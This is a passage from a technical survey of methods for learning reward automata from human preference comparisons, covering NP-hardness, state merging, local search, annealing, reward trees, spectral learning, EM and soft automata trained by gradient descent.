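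With a large alphabet, this penalty becomes excessive. The office example of Toro Icarte and colleagues has up to 256 symbols, so a two-state machine has 512 entries to fill in and a penalty of 355 nats. At 90% agreement, justifying one extra state would take nearly 1,000 answers. If most events leave the state unchanged, listing only the exceptions reduces the penalty. A machine in which a single entry changes the state then has a penalty of ln 512 = 6.2 nats, plus a small amount for specifying the number of exceptions. This smaller penalty assumes that only a few events matter later. An engineer may know this about a task without knowing which events they are.

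### Why finding the smallest machine is hard

Rahmani and Fu prove that, when the comparisons contain no noise, deciding whether some automaton with at most k states agrees with every comparison in a sample is NP-complete. In their automata, a word has the rank of the state in which it ends, and a person may prefer one of two words, be indifferent between them, or call them incomparable. NP-completeness means that a computer can quickly check a proposed automaton, but no known algorithm quickly finds one in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

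Their proof starts from an older problem, deciding whether a finite automaton with at most k states can accept every word on one list and reject every word on another. Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that this is NP-hard, as *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) recounts. Rahmani and Fu turn the two lists into comparisons in which words on the same list are equally preferred and every word on the accept list is preferred to every word on the reject list. Some ranked automaton with k states fits these comparisons exactly when some k-state automaton accepts and rejects the right words. A fast method for fitting the comparisons would therefore also solve the older problem quickly.

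Human choice data often contain no indifferent pairs, because the person has to pick one trajectory. The proof still works without such pairs if the machine gives its whole reward at the end, based on the state where the word finishes. This version of the proof, which is not in Rahmani and Fu's paper, uses only the strict comparisons, in which every accepted word is preferred to every rejected one.

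If a suitable accepting automaton exists, a reward of 1 in its accepting states and 0 elsewhere satisfies every comparison. Conversely, in any reward machine that satisfies every comparison, no accepted word ends in the same state as a rejected word, because the two would have equal scores. Marking each state where an accepted word ends as accepting therefore gives an automaton of the same size that classifies all the words correctly.

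The result also applies to the profile likelihood. When all answers are unanimous, the log profile likelihood is zero exactly when some reward values rank every chosen word above the rejected one. An algorithm that always found the best k-state structure for end rewards would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

The second half of the argument fails for summed rewards, because two words can end in the same state and still have different returns. For example, an automaton that accepts kk and rejects k needs two states, but a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for every key ranks kk above k. The first half still holds, because a Mealy machine can reward each transition with the change in end score, as with the potentials described earlier, and its return then equals the end score up to a constant. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether finding the smallest machine is also NP-hard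 with summed rewards.

The older problem remains NP-complete under several restrictions. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) gives a new proof that it is NP-complete with only two symbols, a claim that earlier work had often repeated. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that it is NP-complete even when the sample consists of the prefixes of one string, which amounts to seeing a machine's output after every step of a single long run.

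The problem remains hard even if we accept a machine somewhat larger than the smallest. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* shows that, for a sample of size n, finding an automaton within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any constant ε above zero. The words in that proof are very short, so a prefix tree has only slightly more than n states. In the worst case, a fast algorithm can therefore guarantee little improvement over the tree. The conversion to strict comparisons does not change the number of states, so this limit also applies to machines that give reward only at the end.

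These results all concern the worst case. An exhaustive search over three or four states can still be feasible, and fast methods may exist for data with helpful properties.

### Merging states

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is fast because it does not have to find the smallest machine for every sample. It first groups words that people were indifferent between, including those linked by a chain of such answers, and gives each group its own rank. It uses the strict comparisons to order the groups. It then builds a prefix tree from all the words. Each state where a sample word ends gets that word's rank, and the other states have no rank.

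The algorithm then goes through the states from the shortest prefix to the longest and tries to merge each with an earlier one. If a merged state has two different next states for the same symbol, the algorithm merges those too. If this puts two different ranks in one state, it cancels the whole merge. In the paper's main example, the algorithm reduces 15 prefixes to four states.

The method can go wrong when it has only one comparison. Suppose the sample contains only the answer that kd is better than dk. The algorithm merges d with the empty word, since nothing in the data separates them. It cannot merge k with the start state, because kd and dk would then share a rank. It then merges kd with the start state, which leaves a two-state machine that gives the higher rank to any word ending in a door. This machine ranks dd as highly as kd, although nobody fetched a key in dd.

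The algorithm merges whatever the sample fails to distinguish, so its guarantee depends on the sample. Rahmani and Fu call a sample characteristic if it meets four conditions:

- The words use every transition of the true minimal machine.
- For any two different states, the sample shows that some continuation leads to different ranks from each.
- At least one word ends in every state.
- The given answers, chained together where necessary, determine the relation between every two words in the sample.

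The algorithm recovers the true minimal machine exactly from a characteristic sample, in time polynomial in the sample's size. This is compatible with NP-completeness because many samples are not characteristic. Nobody can check directly whether a sample is characteristic without already knowing the true machine.

In Rahmani and Fu's experiment, a simulated bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome is pollinating tulips first and then another flower, and the worst is pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Rahmani and Fu drew random words with an average length of three and generated the comparisons from the true automaton, with no human judges and no errors. They ran ten trials for each sample size. When they compared each word with half of the others, the algorithm found the correct automaton in three trials with 100 words, nine with 200 and all ten with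 700. The 700-word runs took about 40 seconds each.

The results were less regular when each word was compared with only a third of the others. The algorithm succeeded in six trials with 200 words but in only three with 300, and all seven failed trials with 300 words broke the fourth condition. Adding words also adds pairs whose relation the answers must determine. Even the successful 200-word samples needed on the order of 10,000 comparisons, far more than most studies could collect from people for a task with three events.

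### Learning by asking questions

REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, chooses which comparisons to request instead of working from a fixed sample. It keeps a table of words, with an unknown value for each, and a teacher compares them. When the teacher judges two words equal, REMAP replaces their unknowns with one. Prefixes with the same row of unknowns become one state, and a constraint solver picks reward values that agree with all the answers. The teacher then checks the proposed machine and, if it is wrong, corrects the value of one word. For a true machine with n states and v possible values, REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 such checks and always finds the smallest correct machine. It did so in 14 simulated tasks, using roughly 1,500 comparisons for a table of 1,000 words. The guarantee requires a teacher who never gives inconsistent answers, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistency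 to future work.

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends the approach from final-state scores to summed and discounted rewards with an algorithm called QUINTIC. Summing creates a new difficulty, because noise-free comparisons cannot always show whether two steps give the same reward. Suppose one word has a return of 3 and another a return of 1, and one more symbol raises them to 5 and 2. The first word has the higher return both before and after, and both steps give a positive reward, so the order of the returns does not show which step's reward was larger. QUINTIC has to guess which rewards are equal and backtrack when a guess fails. It recovered all 25 of its test automata from a simulated teacher, but solving the constraints took a long time for some of them.

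Noisy answers can settle this example because they make the size of a gap measurable. With β = 1, people would prefer the first word 88% of the time before the extra symbol and 95% of the time after it. The gap grows, so the first word's last step must have given more reward.

### What noisy answers do

Rahmani and Fu's method and REMAP both assume that every answer is correct. If nine people prefer kd and one prefers dk, no automaton of any size can fit all ten answers. Mistakes are harder to notice when a study asks each question only once, because a wrong answer may not directly contradict any other answer but may still force the automaton to have extra states. With 10,000 comparisons and an average of one mistake per thousand, the chance that every answer is correct is about 1 in 22,000.

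Both methods rely on people reporting when two words are equally good, so forced choices are a problem even when nobody makes a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally good words show up only as an even split over many answers. If every answer in Rahmani and Fu's sample is a strict preference, each word has its own rank. The algorithm can then never merge two sample words, so the machine has at least as many states as the sample has words. In REMAP, a mistaken report of equality can merge two states that should be separate, and contradictory answers can leave the constraint solver with no solution.

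One remedy is to discard conflicting answers. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines preferences with labels marking single trajectories as acceptable or not, and uses a logic solver to find a small automaton that agrees with both. The algorithm can identify and ignore a limited number of answers that contradict each other, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This lets the search continue, but it discards the proportions that a Bradley-Terry fit uses to estimate the size of a reward.

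Exact methods may still tolerate some noise. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2022) studies L\*, the algorithm behind REMAP, which learns from labels on single words. When a small random fraction of the labels was wrong, the learned automaton was very often closer to the true one than the noisy labels were. The paper also proves that, with random label errors, almost surely no computer program can list exactly the words that the noisy teacher accepts, so a learner that had to match every label could never succeed. Nobody has shown that this tolerance carries over to comparisons.

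Under a penalised profile likelihood, a mistaken answer lowers the score by a limited amount. If the model gives an answer a probability of 10%, explaining it perfectly would gain at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats. With two symbols, going from two states to three raises the number of possible transition tables from 16 to 729 and the structure penalty by 3.8 nats, before any penalty for the new reward values. One such answer therefore cannot justify a third state. If several people give the same surprising answer, the combined gain can exceed the penalty, and the extra state may then reflect a real preference.

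## Searching over automata while re-estimating their rewards

Trying every transition table becomes impractical at about five states. For larger machines, an algorithm can start from one table and change it a little at a time, keeping the changes that help. It must refit the reward values after every change, because values that suited the old table often do not suit the new one.

### The alternating algorithm

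The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run every word in the data through the current table and record the visit counts.
2. Fit the reward values by logistic regression and subtract the penalties for size from the log-likelihood. The result is the table's score.
3. Propose a change to the table.
4. Run the words through the changed table, refit the rewards and compute the new score.
5. Keep the change if the score has risen. Otherwise, undo it.
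6. When many proposals in a row have failed, start again from another random table. At the end, return the best table from all the runs.

A proposal can redirect one transition to a different state, or split a state by adding a copy and sending some of the original's incoming transitions to the copy. It can also merge two states, as in Rahmani and Fu's algorithm.

Each table has a single score because the inner fit is concave. Refitting also takes little compute, since only words that use a changed transition need new visit counts, and the old reward values are a good starting point for the optimiser. After a split, the copy can start with the original's rewards, so the refit begins at exactly the old likelihood.

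The closest published relatives of this algorithm use demonstrations in place of comparisons, or trees in place of automata.

### One accepted move

Suppose 100 people answer each of four questions. They prefer kd to dk by 73 to 27 and kd to kk by the same margin, and they split evenly between dd and dk and between d and k. The key-and-door machine predicts these shares when the door reward is 1 and β = 1.

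The search starts from a two-state table in which both transitions from the start state lead back to it, so no word reaches the second state. The words kd and dk then have the same visit counts, so the model predicts 50% for the comparison between them. The other three questions all depend on the value of a door minus the value of a key. The best single value for that difference is 0.31, which gives a prediction of 58% for all three. The log-likelihood is −273.7.

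The algorithm now redirects k from the start state to the second state, where both transitions lead back to the second state. The door in kd now uses a different transition from the door in dk. After refitting, a door reached from the second state is worth 0.99 more than any other step, and the predictions match all four observed shares. The log-likelihood rises to −255.3. The new table uses three independent combinations of reward values instead of one, and with 400 answers the BIC penalty is 3.0 nats for each. The score therefore rises from −276.7 to −264.3, and the algorithm keeps the change.

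The search would have rejected the same change if it had compared the tables before refitting the rewards. In the first fit, a small penalty on the rewards sets the door's reward to +0.15 and the key's to −0.15, and leaves the unused second state's rewards at zero. With those values, the redirect lowers the log-likelihood by about 10 nats.

Two states and two symbols allow only 16 transition tables, so we can list every score the search could encounter. No word in this data is long enough for it to matter where the second state's transitions lead, so each row below covers four transition tables.

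| k from start leads to | d from start leads to | Log-likelihood | Reward combinations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | −273.7 | 1 | −276.7 |
| start | second | −260.9 | 3 | −269.9 |
| second | second | −262.2 | 2 | −268.2 |
| second | start | −255.3 | 3 | −264.3 |

An algorithm that accepts the first improvement it finds may redirect d before it tries k. This gives a machine that remembers doors, which is two redirects away from the one that remembers keys. Sending k to the second state as well lowers the log-likelihood by 1.3 nats but needs one fewer combination of rewards, so the penalized score rises. Sending d back to the start state raises the score again. Without the penalty, the algorithm would reject the first of these two redirects and keep the wrong machine.

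### Plateaus

A table affects the likelihood only through the return differences it allows between the compared words. If a change to the table keeps the same set of possible differences, the likelihood stays the same, so a search that accepts only improvements will reject the change.

The four tables in the last row above are tied for this reason. In one of them, the agent keeps the key after opening a door. In another, opening the door uses up the key and returns the machine to the start state. Comparing kdd with kdk would distinguish these two tables, since the first table predicts that 73% of people choose kdd and the second predicts 50%. Rahmani and Fu propose, as future work, a learner that selects its own pairs. If a search ends with several tied tables, such a learner could choose a pair for which their predictions differ.

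Some plateaus persist even with more data of the same kind, because the search has to make two changes before either affects the likelihood. Suppose that a door gives a reward only after two keys, and that 73 of 100 people prefer kkd (key, key, door) to kdk. The search starts with three states, and every transition loops back to its own state. Redirecting the first state's k transition to the second state has no effect alone, because both words then have one key in the first state, and one key and one door in the second. Redirecting the second state's k transition to the third state has no effect alone either, because no word reaches the second state. Making both changes raises the log-likelihood from −69.3 to −58.3.

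A single change can also reach −58.3 but produces the wrong machine. If d leads from the first state to the second, the fit can explain the answers by making a key worth less after a door than before one. A search that accepts only improvements will therefore find this machine instead of the intended one.

One remedy is to propose two changes at once. A table with three states and two symbols has 12 single redirects and 60 pairs of redirects. Two of those pairs give the intended machine, because the second and third states can swap roles. With four states and five symbols, there are 60 single redirects and 1,710 pairs, so checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation.

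Accepting changes that leave the score the same lets the algorithm cross a plateau one step at a time. Simulated annealing also sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. If the score falls by Δ, the algorithm keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts high and gradually falls. In the four-question example, undoing the door memory lowers the score by 6.8 nats. The algorithm would accept this change about once in 900 tries at T = 1 and about once in four at T = 5.

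### Annealing from demonstrations

Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing to infer both the transitions and the rewards of a reward machine. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations by a noisy expert, who chooses actions according to

P(action a) ∝ e^(α × Q(a)).

Q(a) is the expert's expected total reward after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and α measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The noise model is the same kind as Bradley-Terry, but it applies to every action along a trajectory.

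To score a candidate machine, the algorithm combines it with a model of the environment, so that each combined state records the agent's position and the machine's state. Rewards in the combined model depend only on the current step, so a standard planning method can compute Q. The algorithm then finds the machine's state before each of the expert's actions by replaying the labels the expert had seen up to that point, and multiplies the probabilities of those actions.

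At first, Topper and colleagues proposed each new machine by changing one entry in either the transition table or the reward table. They found that this was too small a change, because escaping a local optimum often required several changes at once. One reason may be that, as in the key-and-door example, a correct redirect proposed separately from its reward can look harmful until the reward changes too.

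The final method gives every entry in both tables an independent chance of changing to a random value, and ensures that at least one entry changes. The chance starts at 50% and falls until one or two entries change per proposal on average. The method excludes machines with unreachable states and the machine that never gives any reward.

A prior favours simple machines by giving each transition a 3/5 probability of looping back to its own state and a 3/4 probability of zero reward. In a three-state machine, each transition to a different state therefore lowers the log prior by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats compared with a loop, much like the penalty that applies only to exceptions. With α set to 50 and thousands of recorded actions, the likelihoods of similar machines differ so much that this prior would otherwise have no influence. The algorithm therefore divides only the log-likelihood by the temperature.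 In one task, the final temperature is 200, so 200 nats of evidence count as much as one nat of prior. The algorithm returns the machine with the best score after this scaling, which may not be the most probable machine under the original model.

The three tests took place in grid worlds. In "recharge", the agent has to reach a charging station while avoiding lava, and has to dry off first if it gets wet. In "coffee", it has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. "Multi coffee" changes this task so that one dispenser makes strong coffee, with a reward of 2 on delivery, and the other makes weak coffee, with a reward of 1. Topper and colleagues ran the search three times per task, kept the best machine and trained an agent on it. They then measured the average true reward of the expert and the agent.

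| Task | States | Expert actions | Machines sampled per run | Expert reward | Agent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Multi coffee | 4 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent can do better than the expert because it acts optimally on the inferred rewards, while the expert makes mistakes. But the agent's reward is a poor guide to whether the inferred machine is correct. Only the machine for the coffee task was exactly correct. The machine for the recharge task also rewarded charging while wet, which the expert had rarely done. The machine for the multi coffee task had one wrong transition, from holding strong coffee to holding weak coffee after stepping on a decoration. Neither error affected the agent, because its best route avoided situations where they mattered.

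Topper and colleagues also gave the search the true number of states and the set of possible reward values, so it only had to find where each value belonged. They suggest learning the number of states as future work.

### What changes with comparisons

Scoring a candidate automaton takes much less work with preference comparisons because the algorithm does not have to solve a planning problem or know how the environment responds to actions.

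The rewards can also be any real numbers, and the search doesn't have to include them. With three states, four symbols and three possible reward values, annealing over both the transition and reward tables means searching about 280 billion combinations. Fitting the rewards separately leaves only the 531,441 transition tables to search. It also makes changing the number of states simpler. Topper and colleagues point out that varying the number of states would change the size of their reward and transition tables during the search, which would need a more elaborate sampling method. A penalised profile likelihood gives machines of different sizes comparable scores, so a search for the best machine can split and merge states freely.

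However, comparisons contain less information. The three tests used between 10,000 and 30,000 expert actions, each of which was evidence about the machine, while a study with human judges might collect a few hundred answers. The search over comparisons is therefore faster but more likely to end with several machines that fit equally well.

### Reward trees

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) applies the same alternation to a decision tree learned from comparisons. Each branch tests one measurement, such as whether the distance to a goal is below some threshold, and each leaf has a reward. Splitting a leaf or merging two leaves changes the structure. A trajectory's return is the sum over leaves of the number of steps it spends in each leaf times that leaf's reward, just as an automaton's return is a sum of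 visit counts times rewards.

The tree has no memory, however, because it assigns each step to a leaf using only the current state and action. In automaton terms, it learns the alphabet for a one-state machine, whereas the search described above learns the states for a given alphabet.

The fitting method has four steps:

1. Estimate one score for each whole trajectory from the comparisons, using Thurstone's model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution.
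2. Divide each trajectory's score equally among its steps. Each leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that fall in it.
3. Grow the tree by repeatedly choosing the split that most reduces the squared error between the leaf rewards and the divided scores.
4. Merge leaves one pair at a time until a single leaf remains, and keep the size that best predicts the comparisons after a penalty for each leaf.

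The second step is fast, but it can misplace the rewards even when the structure is correct. In the key-and-door machine, the true scores of the four two-symbol words are 1 for kd and 0 for the rest. If the first step finds these scores, the second assigns 0.5 to each symbol of kd. Three of the words contain a first key, so its reward is the average of 0.5, 0 and 0, or about 0.17, instead of 0. A door with the key gets 0.5 instead of 1. The logistic fit avoids this error because it chooses all the rewards together. Bewley and Lecue tried several alternatives and found their method much less sensitive to small changes in the data.

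They tested it on four control tasks, with 600 to 620 comparisons per task, or about an hour of a person's time. When a program generated the answers from the true reward, agents trained on the learned trees matched agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With answers from 62 human participants, the method did nearly as well in balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but it failed in a maze and in a driving task. In the maze, the tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third because most recorded trajectories that got that far reached the food, so the agent had no incentive to finish the route. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to the equal division of credit.

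A later version, in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), uses the Bradley-Terry model in the first step, which made little difference. Choosing splits by how many more comparisons they ordered correctly improved most measures of performance. Choosing them by the comparison likelihood took far more computation and was more likely to overfit. That result may not apply to automata, because the trees' leaf rewards still came from dividing scores equally rather than from maximising the likelihood.

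Bewley and colleagues found that the original method, which kept growing the existing tree whenever new answers arrived, got stuck with poor early choices. They now regrow the tree from scratch each time. In three aircraft-handling tasks, the resulting trees had about 20 leaves and were broadly competitive with neural networks. An automaton search could get stuck in the same way, which is a good reason to restart it from several tables.

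### Automata as matrices

Another way to avoid searching through tables is to use a weighted automaton. This machine stores a vector of real numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and combines the final numbers into one output. For a start vector u, matrices M and an output vector v, the output on the word kd is

u × M_k × M_d × v.

Any reward automaton with n states can be written as a weighted automaton with n + 1 coordinates. The first n coordinates mark the current state, with a 1 for that state and 0 for the others. The last coordinate holds the return so far. Each matrix moves the 1 to the next state and adds the reward for that transition to the total. For the key-and-door machine, the rows of the two matrices are:

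| Row | M_k | M_d |
|---|---|---|
| no key | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| has key | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| total | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The start vector is (1, 0, 0). Reading k changes it to (0, 1, 0), and then reading d changes it to (0, 1, 1). The output vector picks out the last coordinate, so the return is 1. Reading another d gives (0, 1, 2) and a return of 2.

Many other matrices give the same outputs. For any invertible matrix S, replacing u with uS, each M with S⁻¹MS, and v with S⁻¹v leaves the return of every word unchanged, because each S cancels with an S⁻¹. Every Bradley-Terry prediction therefore stays the same too. But the coordinates can lose their meaning. For example, one choice of S turns the vectors after k, kd and kdd into (0, 1, 1), (−1, 2, 3) and (−2, 3, 5). The return is then the third coordinate minus the second, and no coordinate shows whether the agent has the key.

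This matters because the usual way of learning a weighted automaton chooses the coordinates for numerical convenience. Spectral learning begins with a table of scores, called a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the beginning of a word and each column is an ending. For the example, part of the table is:

| Beginning | empty | d | kd |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| kd | 1 | 2 | 2 |

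This table has rank 3, so 3 is the smallest number of coordinates that can reproduce the scores. The algorithm factors the table into two smaller matrices, one for the beginnings and one for the endings. It then solves for M_k and M_d using similar tables with one extra symbol between the beginning and the ending. *WFA-IRL* (Wang, 2021) cites a theorem that any factorisation of the right rank gives a correct automaton. Different factorisations correspond to different choices of S, and the method does not favour the one whose coordinates mean "no key" and "has key".

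Spectral learning avoids local optima because it has no search, but it needs a score for every word in these tables. Comparisons give only the differences between scores, so they can't detect a constant added to every score. This does no harm, because the state coordinates always add up to 1 and the output vector can therefore absorb the constant. Noise is a larger problem, since even this small example has 15 different words and linking them takes at least 14 comparisons. If each comparison needs 400 answers for a standard error of 0.1 / β, those 14 need 5,600. Errors in the scores also tend to raise the rank of the table, so an engineer has to decide how much of it to treat as noise.

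### Learning the structure first

Wang learns the structure of a task with spectral learning and then fits the costs separately. The method starts with 32 successful expert demonstrations, scored 1, and 128 failed random attempts, scored 0. Spectral learning turns these into a weighted automaton that predicts whether a sequence of events completes the task. A planner uses the prediction to decide when a route is finished. A neural network then learns the cost of each action from the successful demonstrations, adjusting the costs until the planner is likely to choose the expert's actions.

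The tests used three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. On 64 new grids per task, the agents' average returns were 0.797, 0.776 and 0.733, almost the same as the expert's 0.798, 0.776 and 0.734. Without the automaton, the agents' returns fell to 0.683, 0.652 and 0.566. The automaton's structure therefore helped, even though the method never revised it after learning the costs.

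The automata were also larger than the tasks seem to require. For a task of picking up a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, the best automaton had five coordinates when the expert was optimal and nine when the expert was noisy. In another task, the automaton recognised only the orders of events that appeared in the demonstrations. The agent moved a ball out of the way before carrying the key towards the door, even when the reverse order would have had a lower cost. Correcting the automaton would have required revising its structure after learning the costs, which a staged method, unlike an alternating one, does not do.

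The staged approach works here because much of the structure can already be inferred from the success scores. Smith and Wang, in *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, instead use a limited number of pairwise human preferences to build a weighted automaton that tracks progress through a task with an unknown order of steps. The automaton then guides the agent's training. In a MiniGrid case study with real human feedback, agents learned tasks with the automaton that they did not learn without it.

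Of these studies, this one has the evidence closest to the joint problem, because real people made the comparisons and the result is a finite model of memory. However, the automaton's purpose is to help an agent learn, which it can do without assigning the right value to each step. For example, an automaton that tracks the order of the key and the door would help an agent even if it gave the door more reward than people's preferences warrant.

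### Expectation-maximisation

If an automaton's transitions are probabilistic, its current state is a hidden variable. Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. It alternates between estimating the hidden states from the current model and updating the model from those estimates, and no round lowers the likelihood.

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues) uses this method to recover a task from an agent's experience. The agent explores at random and observes its position, the labels and whether it receives a reward, but not how far it has progressed through the task. In each round, the algorithm estimates how many times the agent made each hidden transition. It then divides each estimate by the total for all transitions out of the same state to get the transition's new probability.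 This update needs no numerical optimisation.

The method first learns a map of how the agent moves around the grid, then makes one copy for each possible stage of the task. The engineer only has to guess an upper limit on the number of stages, because extra ones appear as duplicates. A procedure called Cone Lumping then turns the result into a deterministic automaton. If two transitions leave the same combined state with the same label, they must lead to the same stage of the task, so it merges their destinations.

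Abate and colleagues tested grids of up to 5 × 5 cells and automata of up to five states. An older method based on logical constraints failed to find the five-state automaton within 150,000 seconds, even on a 3 × 3 grid. Their method found it on a 5 × 5 grid, and Cone Lumping took 0.43 seconds. However, some automata fit the data equally well. If every route to a rewarded place crosses another labelled cell, the rewards are the same whether or not crossing that cell is part of the task. A final step removes labels that the recorded episodes do not require.

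The simple update requires an observed reward at every step. Suppose reading k moves the machine to "has key" with probability 0.5, and a door gives a reward of 1 only in that state. If the agent reads kd and receives 1, the machine must have been in "has key" when it read d, and if the agent receives 0, it must have been in another state. Each reward depends on a single transition, so the algorithm can process the episode one step at a time.

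A comparison gives weaker evidence. If a person prefers kd to dk and β = 1, the probability of that choice is 73% if the machine reached "has key" before the door and 50% if it did not. The estimated probability that it did so rises only from 0.50 to 0.59. If the person prefers dk, it falls to 0.35. If 73 of 100 people prefer kd and 27 prefer dk, the average is 0.53, which becomes the new transition probability. The estimate moves in the right direction, but slowly, and this example assumes the door's reward is already known.

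When the rewards are also unknown, the update has no closed-form solution for them. Even for a given pair of hidden paths, the sigmoid applies to the difference between two returns, each summed over all the steps of a word. The logarithm of the sigmoid therefore does not split into one term per transition, as the log-likelihood of a hidden Markov model does when the path is known, so counting transitions does not give the best rewards. A numerical optimiser can still find them because the objective is concave in the rewards, as it is for a fixed automaton.

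Estimating the hidden paths is harder because the probability of a path through A depends on its total return and on the path through B. The algorithm therefore cannot process the words separately or one step at a time. In a two-state machine, a word of 20 symbols has about a million possible paths, and two such words have about a trillion pairs of paths. An exact method can group paths with the same running total, but when the rewards are arbitrary real numbers, paths rarely share a total unless they use each transition the same number of times.

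## Training probabilistic automata by gradient descent on comparisons

Expectation-maximisation involves pairs of hidden paths because the sigmoid applies to whole returns. A soft automaton needs much less computation because it tracks only the probability of being in each state, which is enough to compute a word's expected return exactly. The expected return changes smoothly with both the transitions and the rewards, so gradient descent can adjust them together.

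### The soft automaton

For each symbol a, a soft automaton with n states has a matrix T_a with n rows and n columns. Row q is the distribution over next states when the machine reads a in state q. The entries come from unrestricted numbers θ, called logits, through the softmax function:

T_a[q, q′] = exp(θ_a[q, q′] / τ) / (sum over s of exp(θ_a[q, s] / τ)).

Each row sums to 1 whatever values the logits take, so an optimiser can change the logits freely. A lower temperature τ makes the distribution sharper. If a row has two logits, 1 and 0, the larger gets a probability of 73% at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1.

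The machine begins in its start state with certainty, so the first state distribution is h_0 = (1, 0, …, 0). Reading the symbol a_t updates it by one multiplication:

h_t = h_(t−1) × T_(a_t).

The model in *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) is a weighted automaton whose coordinates must remain probabilities, so each coordinate still stands for a state.

The model becomes a reward automaton when each state q and symbol a is given a real reward r[q, a]. The expected reward at step t is the sum over states of h_(t−1)[q] × r[q, a_t], and the expected return R̄(w) is the sum of these expected rewards over the word w. In the key-and-door machine, suppose k leads from "no key" to "has key" with probability 0.5. On the word kd, the state distribution after k is (0.5, 0.5), so the expected reward at the door is 0.5. For a two-state machine and a word of 20 symbols, updating the state distribution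 takes only 80 multiplications.

### The comparison loss and its gradient

The expected returns can replace the ordinary returns in the Bradley-Terry model. Training then minimises

−(sum over i of log sigmoid(β × (R̄(A_i) − R̄(B_i)))).

The published soft automata described below use other losses, but the gradient of this loss follows from the definitions. The gradient with respect to the reward values is the same as in the logistic fit, except that expected visit counts replace actual ones. The loss is therefore still convex in the rewards when the transitions are fixed.

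For the transitions, let V_t(q′) be the expected reward from the rest of the word if the machine is in state q′ after step t. The derivative of the expected return with respect to one logit is

(1/τ) × sum over steps t that read a of h_(t−1)[q] × T_a[q, q′] × (V_t(q′) − V̄_t),

where V̄_t is the average of V_t over the next states in row q. An update on one comparison raises the probability of transitions that lead to better-than-average states in the chosen word and lowers the probability of those that do so in the rejected word.

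Suppose that 73 of 100 people prefer kd to dk, and that the key-and-door machine moves from "no key" to "has key" on k with probability p, with all other transitions fixed. The expected return of kd then exceeds that of dk by p × D, where D is how much more a door is worth with the key than without it. Starting from p = 0.5 and D = 0.5, the model predicts that 56% of people prefer kd. The gradient per answer is 0.084 for the reward of a door with the key, but only 0.021 for the logit of the transition to "has key".

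The reward therefore adjusts about four times as fast as the transition. If training continues in small steps with β = 1, it stops at p = 0.62 and D = 1.60, whose product is about 1. The model then predicts the observed 73%, even though it is far from deterministic. Rounding p up to 1 without changing the rewards would raise the prediction to 83%.

Other comparisons can reveal this compromise. For example, reading two keys gives the soft machine two chances to reach "has key", so it predicts that 80% of people prefer kkd to dkk, while the deterministic key-and-door machine still predicts 73%.

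### Two likelihoods

The loss above handles uncertainty about the state by applying the sigmoid to the expected difference in return. A different likelihood applies the sigmoid to the difference in return along each possible pair of state paths, then averages the resulting probabilities.

Suppose trajectory A is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, depending on its path, while trajectory B is always worth 0. With β = 1, applying the sigmoid to the expected difference of 2 gives 0.88. Averaging the sigmoid over paths instead gives (sigmoid(4) + sigmoid(0)) / 2 = (0.98 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.74.

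The average is the right likelihood if the machine really moves at random and the person judges the rewards along the path it took. In the expected-return version, the probabilities are a temporary device for finding a deterministic machine. Both versions become the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood when every transition probability is 0 or 1.

The expected-return version and the path average differ in how uncertain they allow transitions to be. Under the expected-return version, a large enough reward can make up for any unlikely transition. For example, p = 0.01 and D = 100 predict the same choice between kd and dk as p = 1 and D = 1. Under the path average, the probability of choosing kd can never exceed p + 0.5 × (1 − p), however large the reward is. Matching a 73% share therefore needs p to be at least 0.46, and matching a 95% share needs it to be at least 0.90. Strong agreement among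 people thus pushes the transitions towards certainty under the path average, but not under the expected-return version.

But the path average has the same computational problem as expectation-maximisation, because computing it requires the whole distribution of returns, not just its mean. The average can be estimated from sampled paths, but this adds noise to the gradient. For most purposes, using expected returns and sharpening the transitions in another way is probably more practical.

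A soft automaton makes a fresh random choice at every step, so neither likelihood represents uncertainty about which single transition table is correct. If one fixed table were correct but unknown, a k that failed to lead to "has key" once would fail every time, and a second k would not improve the chances.

### Why training can stall

The gradient for the transitions depends on differences between the rewards, and the gradient for the rewards depends on differences between the transitions. If all states give the same reward for the same symbol, V_t is the same for every state, so the transitions have no gradient.

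Suppose all transitions are uniform. In a Moore machine, where rewards belong to states, the first symbol spreads the distribution evenly over the states, and it stays even after that. Every state then has the same expected visit count, so every state's reward has the same gradient. If the rewards are also equal, training on pairs of equal-length words can't start.

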